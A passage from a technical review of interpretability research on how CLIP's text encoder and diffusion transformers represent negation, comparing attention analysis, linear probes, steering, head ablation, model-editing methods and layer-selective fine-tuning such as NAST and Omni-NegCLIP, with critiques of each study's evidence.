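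Later image generators rely less on CLIP. According to *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025), Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 combine token states from two CLIP encoders with those from T5. FLUX.1 takes token states only from T5 and uses one pooled CLIP vector to scale and shift its activations. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, the CLIP token states come from the penultimate layer (*Tiny-Engram*, 2026), so CLIP's last block can affect the image only through the pooled vector.

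The CLIP tokens may not give the generator much information either. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) trained classifiers on token states inside Stable Diffusion 3.5 to detect whether the image would omit a requested object. With 654 samples covering 67 objects, classifiers on the T5 tokens were most accurate midway through generation, while those on the CLIP tokens had low accuracy throughout. This evidence is only correlational and covers omitted objects, not everything a prompt can specify.

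In these newer designs, the text states also keep changing after they leave the text encoder, because text and image tokens attend to each other inside the generator. *Padding Tone* found that the padding states in FLUX hold almost nothing useful when they leave the encoder. But when the padding states were the only text states the image tokens could use throughout generation, the images had a CLIPScore of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for an empty prompt and 0.33 for the full one. The padding had picked up content inside the generator, which a map of the text encoder would not show.

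Much of the recent work therefore looks for concepts in the generator:

- *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) patched text states from different layers of FLUX.2 Klein, a model that edits a reference image. It chose the eighth block of one type as the point where the text tokens should have absorbed the reference, judging by example images for five tasks.
- *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) measures how much each layer's attention carries from a concept's tokens to the image, then gives the selected layers a prompt without the concept.
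- *Concept Guidance* (2026) skipped layers of FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-α, another open generator, and found that a layer's importance varied strongly with the concept.

The text encoder causes some errors in generated images. Given "a standing zebra to the right of a city bus station", FLUX may draw a zebra crossing. Kaplan and colleagues collected 110 prompts with such ambiguous words. In the output of T5, FLUX's text encoder, they replaced the states of the misread phrase with the states T5 produces when it encodes that phrase alone. Misreadings fell from 94% to 14% in one version of FLUX and from 79% to 20% in another, so the mistake was evidently in T5's output. Since they patched only that output, the experiment cannot show which layer the mistake arose in.

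## Evidence from attention, probes and removed heads

Researchers have also looked for negation in CLIP's text encoder without swapping states between sentences. They have measured which positions each attention head attends to, trained linear probes to detect negation in hidden states, and removed heads to see how the score changes. These methods measure different things, so they can point to different layers without contradicting the tracing map.

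| Method | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | How much a head draws on each position | Whether the content it fetches affects the score |
| Linear probe | Whether a linear classifier can read a property from a state | Whether later blocks use that property |
| Ablation | How the score changes without a component's output | Which part of the sentence the component was handling |

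### Attention heads that respond to "no"

Quantmeyer and colleagues searched for heads that attend more to "no" than to "some" in the same place. For each head, they compared how much attention every position gives to that token in the two sentences, kept the largest difference, and averaged it over the items:

$$a_{lh}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_q\left[A^{\text{no}}_i(q,p_{\text{no}})-A^{\text{some}}_i(q,p_{\text{no}})\right]$$

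Here $A_i(q,p)$ is the share of attention that position $q$ gives to position $p$ in item $i$, for head $h$ of layer $l$. Positions before the negator cannot attend to it and always contribute a difference of 0, so the measure is never negative.

Only about eight of the 96 heads (8%) exceed 0.1, and most of these are in early layers. The most selective is head 2 in layer 4, where the full stop attends to "no". The tracing map also shows much of the effect arriving at this layer and position. This agreement is informative because attention weights involve neither a patch nor an image.

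When the negation is in the caption, the first noun token also attends selectively to "no". This measurement doesn't use images, so the difference between the two halves of VALSE must come from their sentences. The noun's larger tracing effect in negated captions is therefore probably related to wording too.

Quantmeyer and colleagues repeated the measurement on 554 negated sentences from the CANNOT collection, such as "Medical organizations recommend no alcohol during pregnancy for this reason". They replaced "no" with "some" to make the counterparts. Most selective attention was again in layers 1 to 4. Head 2 in layer 4 scored high, but head 1 in layer 2 scored highest, so the results only partly match those from VALSE. Still, they show that head 2 in layer 4 responds to "no" outside the "There are no" pattern, which neither tracing study tested.

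Language models show a similar early transfer. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that early attention layers move information about "not" to the phrase it negates and that later layers play little role. In CLIP, the early transfer for negated foils goes mainly to the full stop, so the two cases are more alike in timing than in destination.

Selective attention doesn't predict whether CLIP gets an item right. For every head with selective attention above 0.1, the correlation with $d$ is between -0.2 and 0.2, so it accounts for less than 4% of the variance. But this is a weak test of whether the heads matter. Every item with the caption "There are no people." has the same attention weights, while $d$ varies with the picture. Also, if a stronger response to "no" generally lowers a sentence's score, it raises $d$ for negated foils and lowers it for negated captions, so pooling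 the two types of item would hide the relation.

The measure can also miss heads that transfer the negation. If $v$ is the vector that a head reads from the negator's position, the difference it passes on from there is

$$A^{\text{no}}v^{\text{no}}-A^{\text{some}}v^{\text{some}}=A^{\text{some}}\left(v^{\text{no}}-v^{\text{some}}\right)+\left(A^{\text{no}}-A^{\text{some}}\right)v^{\text{no}}$$

Selective attention reflects only the second term. A head that always gives half its attention to this position has a selective attention score of 0, but it still passes on half the difference between the two vectors.

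Conversely, a head can attend strongly to a position that carries no information about the sentence. *CLIP Tricks You* (Lee and Choi, 2026) measured attention in the last layer of a larger CLIP text encoder. EOT gave 0.68 of its attention to the start token and 0.14 to the words describing the object. Lee and Choi conclude that this makes it harder for EOT to capture the text's meaning. But the causal mask makes the start token's state the same in every sentence, so the differences between sentences all come through the remaining third of the attention. The weights alone don't show how large those differences are.

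### Reading negation from the EOT state

Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 captions from COCO and had a language model write a negated version of each, using varied negation words. They trained a linear classifier at every layer to distinguish the originals from the negations using only the EOT state. At layer 4, accuracy on held-out captions was at least 99% in all three CLIP models they tested. Negation was easier to detect in the intermediate layers than in early or late ones.

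This is compatible with the tracing map, where the early effects are largest, because those effects are at "no", while the probe reads EOT. At layer 0, a probe on EOT can learn only the sentence's length. It can detect negation only after attention has carried information from the negator to EOT. A probe at "no" would succeed at layer 0 merely by recognising the word.

After layer 4, probe accuracy and the tracing effect diverge. On VALSE, copying the EOT state at layer 4 reproduces less than a fifth of the effect, although the probe already detects negation there almost perfectly. In the last layers, the effect at EOT rises to 1 while the probe becomes less accurate. A probe needs only a consistent difference between the two kinds of sentence, however small. The tracing effect also depends on how later blocks use the state and what they take from other positions, which still hold the "some"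 version.

The probe's 99% accuracy also does not show that EOT represents what the sentence denies. A classifier that only detected "no", "not" and "without" might do nearly as well. "A dog but no cat" and "a cat but no dog" have the same label, so the probe never has to connect the negator with an object. People wrote the original captions and a language model wrote the negations, so differences in style may also help the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that probes in general may detect something merely correlated with the property being studied.

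A better test would distinguish negation from the mere presence of a word like "no". Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, mention the phrases "no smoking sign" and "no fewer than 3 dogs", which contain "no" but assert that the sign and the dogs are present. A probe for negation should classify both as affirmative. Another test would train a probe to identify which of two objects named in a caption is negated.

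### Steering along the probe's direction

Sammani and colleagues went beyond reading the state and changed it. The weights of a linear probe define a direction $w$, which they scaled to length 1. For negated queries, they moved the EOT state towards it at every layer:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,w$$

They used $\alpha = 0.13$, the value that gave the best retrieval results. If $w$ is at right angles to the state, a step of this size turns the state by about 8.5 degrees.

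In the SimpleNeg test, each model searches 25,000 COCO photographs using 900 queries such as "a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier". Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, checks whether a retrieved photograph fits the query and whether the excluded object is absent. The table gives the share of queries for which the top photograph passes both checks, as judged by three sizes of Qwen3-VL. NegCLIP, ConCLIP and CLIP-CC12M are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on data that includes negation.

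| Top-1 accuracy on SimpleNeg | 32B judge | 8B judge | 4B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 44.9% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
| ConCLIP | 30.7% | 31.7% | 30.9% |
| NegCLIP | 46.0% | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| CLIP-CC12M | 53.1% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Steered CLIP | 54.3% | 53.7% | 54.0% |

Steering improves CLIP by 7 to 9 points. It scores higher than CLIP-CC12M, which needed 12 million training examples, with the largest of three judges but not with the two smaller ones. When scores are averaged over the top five photographs, steering leads with all three judges. On ten queries about unusual scenes, such as "a giraffe but not outdoors", the steered model's top result was right eight times and the original model's six times.

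Shifting the EOT state along this direction can therefore affect the ranking. That doesn't show that unmodified CLIP relies on the direction, or that any particular layer computes negation. Steering only the layers where the probe was most accurate made no notable difference.

It is also unclear why the method works, because $w$ is the same for every query. Consider steering only after the last block, and leave out the normalisation before the final projection $P$. The score of image $I$ is then proportional to

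$$(1-\alpha)\,f(I)\cdot Ph+\alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,f(I)\cdot Pw$$

The second term favours the same photographs whether the query contains "no fridge" or "no cashier". These photographs might contain fewer objects and so match many negated queries by default. Steering in earlier layers could have a more specific effect, because it changes what information the EOT token takes from the noun in later blocks. Comparing $w$ with a random direction, and steering affirmative queries too, would help distinguish these explanations.

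How the direction was fitted also matters. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) warns that, because of sampling noise, even directions a network doesn't use covary slightly with the property being probed. It recommends choosing a probe's regularisation strength (the size of the penalty on large weights) by how faithfully the direction behaves under intervention. Sammani and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by its effect on retrieval, but fitted the direction itself to classify captions.

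Removing the direction from the EOT state and measuring $d$ again would test whether unmodified CLIP uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes similar earlier work on language models, called amnesic probing, which found that a probe's accuracy need not match the property's importance for the task. If the removal erased the property completely and left unrelated information intact, a large drop in the size of $d$ on VALSE would be much stronger evidence that CLIP uses the direction than the probe's 99% accuracy.

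### A negation signal too weak to change the ranking

Alshehri and colleagues found a negation signal in CLIP's final text vectors, but it has little effect on how the model ranks images. CLIP ViT-B/32 ranks COCO photographs almost identically for "a X" and "no X", with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X", a photograph without the object scores higher than one with it in only 11.2% of comparisons.

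Yet adding "not" to "X" shifts the text vector by a distance equal to 31% of its length. The shift points in a similar direction for different objects, with an average cosine of 0.62. Ranking photographs by this shift alone puts a photograph without the object first in 70% of comparisons. In the full text vector, however, the part that represents the object outweighs the shift.

To isolate the signal, Alshehri and colleagues split the vector for a negated phrase into a component along the vector for the object and a remainder at right angles to it. Amplifying the remainder raised accuracy on negated queries from 12% to about 66%. The remainder's usefulness depends on the wording:

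| Phrase | Comparisons the remainder alone gets right (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|
| "not a X" | 65% |
| "without a X" | 59% |
| "lacking a X" | 55% |
| "no X" | 53% |

For "no", the word used in VALSE, the remainder is barely better than chance.

The remainders for different objects also resemble each other, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65. But when Alshehri and colleagues used one object's remainder to rank photographs for another object, accuracy fell from 65% to 51%. Most of what the remainders share therefore seems to mark the sentence as negated without helping to exclude the right object. A single steering direction probably captures mainly this shared part, so its success on SimpleNeg is harder to attribute to understanding which object the sentence denies.

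As with negation, CLIP encodes which attribute belongs to which object but largely ignores this information when matching text to images. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained probes that could read the pairing from text vectors alone and from image vectors alone.

### When readable states have no effect, and unreadable ones do

Huang and Chang (2025) compare probes and patching directly in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid, which it did with 100% accuracy. They then probed its states for the total count and patched them between images with different counts. The model's CLS token gathers information for the final answer, as EOT does in CLIP's text encoder.

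| State | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Shape, final layers | Yes, above 90% | No |
| CLS, middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the most surprising. Huang and Chang took an image with two shapes and another with only one of them. Copying the shared shape's state from the first image into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2. That state evidently carried information about the rest of the image that the probe barely detected, which may be partly because the probe was trained on only 750 images. Patching didn't transfer an exact count. In one example, copying a shape's state from an image with three shapes into an image with one raised the answer to 2, but never to 3.

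Part of the result in the second row follows from the design. If the classifier reads only CLS, as is standard, patching a shape after the last block cannot change the answer, just as patching "no" after CLIP's last block cannot change the score.

CLS in the middle layers most closely parallels CLIP's EOT at layer 4. The information is already readable, but later blocks keep adding information from other positions to the state, so replacing the state has little effect. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 image pairs and regard their account of the mechanism as preliminary.

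### Removing heads from a medical CLIP

Ablation tests a component's influence directly, but the only head-by-head map for negation in these studies uses a single prompt. In *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning*, Vu and Sheshappanavar (2025) fine-tuned two versions of CheXagent, a model for chest X-rays. In the original and both fine-tuned versions, they set the output of each of the 96 attention heads to zero, one at a time, and measured the change in similarity between an X-ray and the prompt "No evidence of pleural effusion."

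In the original model, only a few heads had much effect. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning spread the effect over more heads, and removing some of them raised the similarity. After fine-tuning with explicitly opposed captions and images, the heads that supported the match clustered in the middle and late layers. Vu and Sheshappanavar interpret this as deeper and more consistent processing of negation.

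Each map uses one prompt and one X-ray, so the pattern could easily change with another pair. The study's 99 prompts belong to a separate retrieval test. More importantly, the ablation has no affirmative control. Removing a head that helps the encoder represent "pleural effusion" would lower the similarity whether or not the sentence contained "no". Repeating the removal with "Evidence of pleural effusion." and comparing the two changes would isolate the head's contribution to negation.

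Zeroing a head removes everything it contributes, including what the two sentences have in common, whereas causal tracing transfers only what differs between them. The late cluster is therefore weak evidence about negation, and even weaker evidence about the original encoder, since it appeared only after fine-tuning.

The VALSE study's measure of localisation is low in the middle layers for negated foils, although Vu and Sheshappanavar cite the study as showing that negation is strongest there.

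### What syntax probes found in the early layers

Some explanations of early-layer effects are based on grammar. *Omni-NegCLIP*, for example, suggests that training the front layers helps because they represent syntax better, and identifying what a negator applies to requires syntax. Probes published in 2024 only partly support this.

In *Seeing Syntax*, Dumpala, Arps and colleagues (2024) trained probes to reconstruct a sentence's grammatical tree from the states of its words. The labelled attachment score is the percentage of words that the probe connects to the right word with the right relation. The table compares CLIP ViT-B/32 with a CLIP variant built on the language model XLM-RoBERTa, with an ordinary language model, and with a model trained to produce sentence vectors.

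| Labelled attachment score | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 33.0 | 26.3 | 17.3 |
| CLIP with XLM-RoBERTa | 22.6 | 35.9 | 15.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 34.5 | 64.4 | 53.7 |
| Sentence-MiniLM | 34.0 | 57.6 | 22.8 |

CLIP scores higher at layer 0 than at layers 6 and 12, but layer 0 comes before any attention, so it holds no information about context. RoBERTa scores about the same at layer 0. A probe can predict many relations from the words alone; for example, "the" is nearly always a determiner. Dumpala and colleagues also mention an initial rise in CLIP's lower layers, which would be better evidence of early processing. Accuracy on the type of relation alone is higher at layer 6 (71.8%) than at layer 0 (64.9%), so the early blocks add some grammatical information.

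CLIP's text vector doesn't use the final states of the words, so training doesn't push the encoder to preserve grammar in them. This explains the low scores at layer 12.

The results for determiners are the most relevant to negation, because "no" in "no giraffes" is a determiner. At layer 6, the probe identifies determiners with 95.1% accuracy but connects only 18.1% of them to the right word, compared with 84.0% in RoBERTa. CLIP's causal mask probably contributes to this gap, because it prevents the determiner from attending to the noun after it, while RoBERTa attends in both directions. The mask can't be the whole explanation, because the variant with XLM-RoBERTa also attends in both directions and reaches only 35.9 overall at layer 6.

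### Generating images from intermediate layers

In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to examine the text encoder's states. They took the states of all tokens, including padding, at an intermediate layer, applied the encoder's final normalisation, and generated an image from them. They did this at every fourth layer of the 24-layer CLIP text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1, and also with the T5 encoder in DeepFloyd.

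Individual objects appeared in early layers, while correct relations between them appeared much later. For prompts with two coloured objects, CLIP's states produced both objects at earlier layers than both colours. Toker and colleagues describe the early representations as a "bag of concepts". These results fit the view that early layers mostly carry information about separate words and later layers combine them.

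The order in which objects appeared also differed between the encoders. In CLIP, the noun mentioned first tended to appear first, whatever its grammatical role. When the grammatically dominant noun came second in the sentence, the first noun still appeared earlier in 54.9% of cases, and the dominant noun in 27.9%. In T5, the dominant noun appeared earlier in 51.6% of such cases. Toker and colleagues suggest the training objective as a possible reason. CLIP's mask is another possible reason, because positions between the two nouns can draw on the first noun but not the second.

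Like a probe, this method shows what a particular model, here the image generator, can extract from a state. The generator learned to use finished text states, so an earlier state could contain a relation in a form the generator cannot turn into an image. Toker and colleagues did not test negation, which would be harder to judge from pictures. If an early image had no giraffes, the encoder might have applied "no" to them, or it might not yet have represented them in a form the generator could use.

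## Evidence from training or editing selected layers

If tracing finds the layer that processes negation, changing that layer should change how CLIP handles negation. Success is weak evidence for the tracing result unless the same change fails in other layers. Several studies have treated success in the layer identified by tracing as confirmation, but the studies that tested other layers mostly found that changing those works too.

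### Editing facts in GPT-J

The most thorough check was done on language models. After tracing facts in GPT, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME, which makes a small change to the output matrix of one MLP so that the model returns a new fact about a subject. They chose the layer from averaged tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested fact by fact whether tracing predicts where such an edit works.

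They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and took the largest effect across all tokens as the layer's tracing effect. They also used ROME at nine layers to insert a false answer, such as "Sweden". They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the maximum possible rise.

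The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect a ceiling effect, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights may move, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. This left more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most in a task designed to resemble tracing, where the edited model has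 to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

Their explanation is that a transformer accumulates information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows which states carry a fact during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) compared attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness in a language model with 16 randomly chosen heads. Under a simple standard intervention, the two sets behaved very differently. When the study searched for the best possible intervention on each set, the random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to the effect of training the full model for truthfulness. A location can therefore seem special only because the intervention used to test it was too simple.

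### Two ways of editing CLIP's text encoder

Something similar seems to have happened with the text encoder in Stable Diffusion. Basu and colleagues, who had traced visual concepts to the attention output of block 1, built an editing method on that finding and called it DiffQuickFix. It changes only the matrix $W$ that produces this output. To replace the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, for example, it takes the vector $k$ that enters the matrix at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and the output $v$ that "Taj Mahal" would have produced, and solves

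$$\min_W \sum_i \lVert Wk_i - v_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W-W_0\rVert^2$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $\lambda$ limits the change. This has an exact solution, so an edit takes less than a second. After an edit to the US president, the images' average CLIPScore for Donald Trump fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and for Joe Biden it rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

Basu and colleagues then applied the same edit to each of the other eleven blocks (numbered 1 to 11). Most studies omit this kind of comparison. They found that none of these edits had the intended effect, and concluded that identifying the causal state matters for targeted editing.

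It isn't independent of the tracing, however. For a single pair of captions, the solution gives

$$Wk=\frac{\lVert k\rVert^2\,v+\lambda\,W_0k}{\lVert k\rVert^2+\lambda}$$

If $\lambda$ is small compared with $\lVert k\rVert^2$, the edited matrix returns $v$. The edit is then a permanent version of the tracing experiment's patch and puts late blocks at the same disadvantage. With a fixed $\lambda$, the edit is also weaker in any block where $k$ is short.

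The failures of DiffQuickFix suggest that it changes how the encoder represents a name, while the generator can still generate the concept. The edit held up against most paraphrases, but after it removed Van Gogh's style, the prompt "Starry night painting" still produced that style. After it replaced the Eiffel Tower, the tower still appeared in pictures of Paris scenery.

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) also edits the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but changes MLPs instead of attention. It searches for an MLP output at the last subject token that moves the prompt's final EOT state close to that of the target and away from those of the old answer and unrelated texts. It then writes this output into the MLP's second matrix with a ROME-style update. For example, it can make "The Prince of Wales" produce pictures of Prince William instead of Prince Charles.

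Arad and colleagues chose a layer by trying the MLPs of blocks 1 to 11, which they number 0 to 10. The table shows results for five of these layers on two sets of edits. Edits in the TIME set change default assumptions, such as the colour of roses, and those in the RoAD set change roles and appearances. Efficacy is the share of images that a separate CLIP model matches to the new target rather than the old one. The combined score is the geometric mean of how well an edit carries over to related prompts and how well it leaves unrelated ones unchanged.

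| Edited MLP | TIME: efficacy | TIME: combined | RoAD: efficacy | RoAD: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 77.7% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Block 4 | 95.5% | 78.9% | 100% | 90.6% |
| Block 8 | 94.0% | 79.0% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Block 10 | 94.5% | 81.7% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Block 11 | 99.0% | 81.6% | 99.6% | 93.4% |

Efficacy was at least 91% in every block tested, compared with 4% on the TIME test set and 1% on the RoAD test set without an edit. The differences between blocks are small, and the RoAD figures come from only ten edits. The search left out block 12, where the method couldn't have worked because a change at the subject token would come too late to reach EOT.

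Basu and colleagues also restored MLP outputs in their tracing, and none passed the test. Yet editing any of the MLPs that Arad and colleagues tried could change the generated image. The two editing methods differ in much the same way as the simple and optimised interventions on truthfulness. DiffQuickFix inserts the output that another caption would have produced, which may be too weak by itself in a late block. ReFACT optimises a vector so that the remaining blocks produce the right result.

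Arad and colleagues found that edits to facial expressions, such as anger or surprise, worked better in the encoder's lower layers, and they conclude that these layers encode more of the emotions. By the same reasoning, the higher layers would hold most other facts, since edits worked best in block 10 for TIME and block 8 for RoAD. The DiffQuickFix results would place both styles and facts in block 1. These results all describe the same encoder, so at least some of the apparent locations depend on the method.

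### How NAST turns tracing effects into training weights

For negation itself, the evidence comes from training. NAST stands for Negation-Aware Selective Training, a method that Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026) propose in *Layer-Specific Fine-Tuning for Improved Negation Handling in Medical Vision-Language Models*, along with the X-ray tracing map. It fine-tunes CLIP ViT-B/32 with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to each chosen matrix, here the attention projections of the text encoder. The image encoder doesn't change. During training, NAST multiplies the gradient $g_l$ of the corrections in layer $l$ by a power of the layer's scaled tracing effect $\alpha_l$:

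$$\tilde g_l=\alpha_l^{\,\beta}\,g_l$$

The exponent $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour layers with large effects. Abbasi and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and compute the effects once, before training. Min–max scaling sets the lowest $\alpha$ to 0, so the layer with that $\alpha$ gets no training at any positive $\beta$.

The layer averages in the X-ray map drop at layer 4, so the lowest average is probably at that layer or just after it. On VALSE, block 4 moves most of the effect away from "no" when the foil is negated. If the weight for layer 4 applies to block 4, NAST may not train the block that does the most to pass "no" on to the rest of the sentence.

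It's uncertain which weight goes with which block, though, because the paper doesn't explain how it assigns the effects of 13 traced layers to 12 blocks. The February 2026 version places the strongest effects in layers 1 to 4, and the newest version places them in layers 0 to 3. This may be only a change in numbering, but a shift of one layer determines whether block 4 gets a large weight or almost none.

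### How much of the gain comes from the layer weights?

The results in the table are good. Recall@1 is how often the right caption ranks first for an image, and claim accuracy is how often the model picks the right description from a set. The gap is the difference in accuracy between two versions of 6,965 questions, one with phrases such as "no pneumonia" and one with affirmative equivalents such as "aerated alveoli". The NegBench model is a CLIP model that Alhamoud and colleagues trained on everyday images with negated captions.

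| | Recall@1 | Claim accuracy | Recall@1 without negation | Affirmative–negated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 23.5% | 24.6% | 41.8% | 15.4 points |
| Standard fine-tuning | 34.6% | 38.9% | 50.6% | 9.8 points |
| NegBench model | 43.1% | 48.7% | 53.8% | 6.3 points |
| NAST | 49.5% | 55.6% | 54.6% | 2.8 points |

NAST's recall@1 is 14.9 points higher than standard fine-tuning's, but the two methods differ in more than the layer weights. NAST trains on single captions with CLIP's usual contrastive loss and on sets of claims with a second loss, which rewards choosing the true claim among close alternatives, such as "There is no consolidation" or a claim with the wrong location. Standard fine-tuning leaves out the claim sets because the contrastive loss can't use them. NAST therefore uses more data and trains on the kind of task that claim accuracy measures. It also beats standard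 fine-tuning by 4 points on captions without negation, where there is no obvious reason for weights chosen for negation to help.

Abbasi and colleagues also varied $\beta$ with everything else fixed, which is more informative about the weights. The middle columns below show how the rule affects layers with different $\alpha$.

| $\beta$ | Factor if $\alpha=0.5$ | Factor if $\alpha=0.1$ | Factor if $\alpha=0$ | Recall@1 |
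|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0 | 47.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0 | 49.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 48.2% |

At $\beta=0.1$, the factors are nearly equal in all layers but the lowest, and recall@1 is 47.8%, which accounts for 13.2 points of the 14.9-point improvement. Weighting the layers more unequally adds at most 1.7 points, and only 0.4 at $\beta=1$, where the factors equal the scaled tracing effects. The standard deviation over three training runs is about half a point, so the 1.7-point gain may well be real, but it is a small part of the improvement.

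To compare the methods on matched data, Abbasi and colleagues retrained the NegBench model on the X-ray claim sets with exactly four claims and trained NAST on the same subset. Recall@1 was 46.2% for NegBench and 48.7% for NAST, so NAST's lead shrank from 6.4 points to 2.5. They attribute the remaining lead to the layer weights, but the NegBench model kept its own loss, so the two training methods differed in more than the layer weights.

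Isolating the weights would require NAST's data, losses and LoRA corrections with different weights:

- Uniform weights would test whether weighting helps at all.
- Shuffled weights, the same values assigned to random layers, would test whether the particular layers matter.
- Reversed weights would favour the layers with the smallest effects.

The paper reports no accuracy for any of these controls. Its results for two biomedical versions of CLIP don't supply the missing comparisons, because they compare NAST only with the untuned models. Even if NAST clearly outperformed shuffled weights, the tracing of negation might not be the reason, since the procedure partly fixes the layer averages for any pair of words. Weights from a map of "left" against "right" would be a useful fourth control.

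### Adam cancels most of the scaling

There is also a puzzle about how the rule works at all. Abbasi and colleagues train with AdamW, a version of the optimiser Adam, and write that scaling the gradients in effect gives each layer its own learning rate. This would be true of plain gradient descent, where half the gradient means half the step. Adam divides by the gradient's recent size. For a single parameter, its step is

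$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $s$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every gradient by a constant $c$ multiplies $m$ by $c$ and $s$ by $c^2$, so the step becomes

$$-\eta\,\frac{c\,m}{c\sqrt{s}+\epsilon}=-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{s}+\epsilon/c}$$

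The factor $c$ appears only in $\epsilon/c$. For a layer with $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$, $c$ is 0.32, so the scaling raises $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to about $3\times10^{-8}$. Unless the gradients are that small, the layer trains almost as fast as it would without the rule. The scaling doesn't affect AdamW's weight decay, which is a separate step that doesn't depend on the gradient. Only a factor of exactly 0 makes much difference, because it stops the layer from learning.

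Applied literally, then, NAST would freeze one layer and train the rest almost equally, whatever the value of $\beta$. The update sizes in the paper don't fit this. With uniform fine-tuning, the three layers with the largest tracing effects account for 28.4% of the total weight change. Freezing one of twelve equally trained blocks would raise that share only to about 31%, but with NAST it is 52.6%. For the top five layers, the share rises from 41.7% with uniform fine-tuning to 69.3% with NAST.

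The training code may scale Adam's steps instead of the gradients, or set a learning rate for each layer, and either would produce the reported shift. In March 2026, the front page of the public *NAST* repository listed code for building the datasets, causal tracing and evaluation, but no training script, so it doesn't show which method the code uses. If the code scales the gradients before Adam, the differences in results between values of $\beta$ are probably due to chance, and the reported update sizes need another explanation.

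### Training the front layers in Omni-NegCLIP

*Omni-NegCLIP* compares layers without tracing. It fine-tunes each of the 12 blocks in CLIP ViT-B/32's text encoder separately, together with the final projection, and keeps everything else fixed. It does this once for each of two kinds of negation. CC-Neg tests whether the model rejects a caption that describes an object in the picture as absent. NegRefCOCOg tests whether it finds the picture that lacks what the caption describes as absent. On both tests, training an early block gave clearly higher accuracy than training a later one.

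This is better evidence about layers than NAST provides, since each block gets the same data, loss and number of steps. Under these conditions, training the front blocks works better. However, the same learning rate may not suit every block. AdamW moves parameters by roughly similar amounts per step in every block, but a change in block 1 passes through eleven more blocks and could move the text vector further. Tuning the learning rate separately for each block would show whether the later blocks are worse at learning negation or only slower.

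The final model trains several blocks at once on both kinds of negation. *Omni-NegCLIP* compares four choices:

| Trained blocks | CC-Neg | NegRefCOCOg |
|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified CLIP) | 65.70% | 57.73% |
| First 4 | 99.56% | 62.95% |
| First 5 | 99.58% | 62.73% |
| First 6 | 99.60% | 64.55% |
| All 12 | 99.47% | 63.18% |

Training only the first six blocks gives the best results on both benchmarks. The paper suggests that the later blocks hinder learning because they represent syntax less well, but the differences are too small to support this. Every NegRefCOCOg accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 1/440, which suggests a test of 440 items. Training the first six blocks would then give 284 correct answers, and training all twelve would give 278. That difference is about 1.4 percentage points, which is well within chance because each score has a sampling error of about 2.3 points.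 On CC-Neg, accuracy is close to 100% whichever blocks are trained.

The design of the loss matters more. Removing the term that pulls an image towards its correct negated caption lowers NegRefCOCOg accuracy from 64.55% to 54.77%. A different required distance between the two captions' vectors lowers it to 59.77%. Two earlier methods that train all the transformer layers do about as well as *Omni-NegCLIP* on the kind of negation they were built for. CoN-CLIP reaches 99.70% on CC-Neg, and NegationCLIP reaches 63.86% on NegRefCOCOg, which would be three fewer correct items than *Omni-NegCLIP*. There is also no run that trains only the last six blocks together.

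### Why training can work in a layer that did not process negation

The single-block results still need explaining, because they do favour the front of the encoder. A weaker version of the toy encoder shows how this can happen without any early processing of negation. As before, the state at "no" has a negation slot with the value 1, block 4 copies it to EOT, and block 8 combines it with the noun. Now suppose that block 8 responds too weakly, as CLIP seems to:

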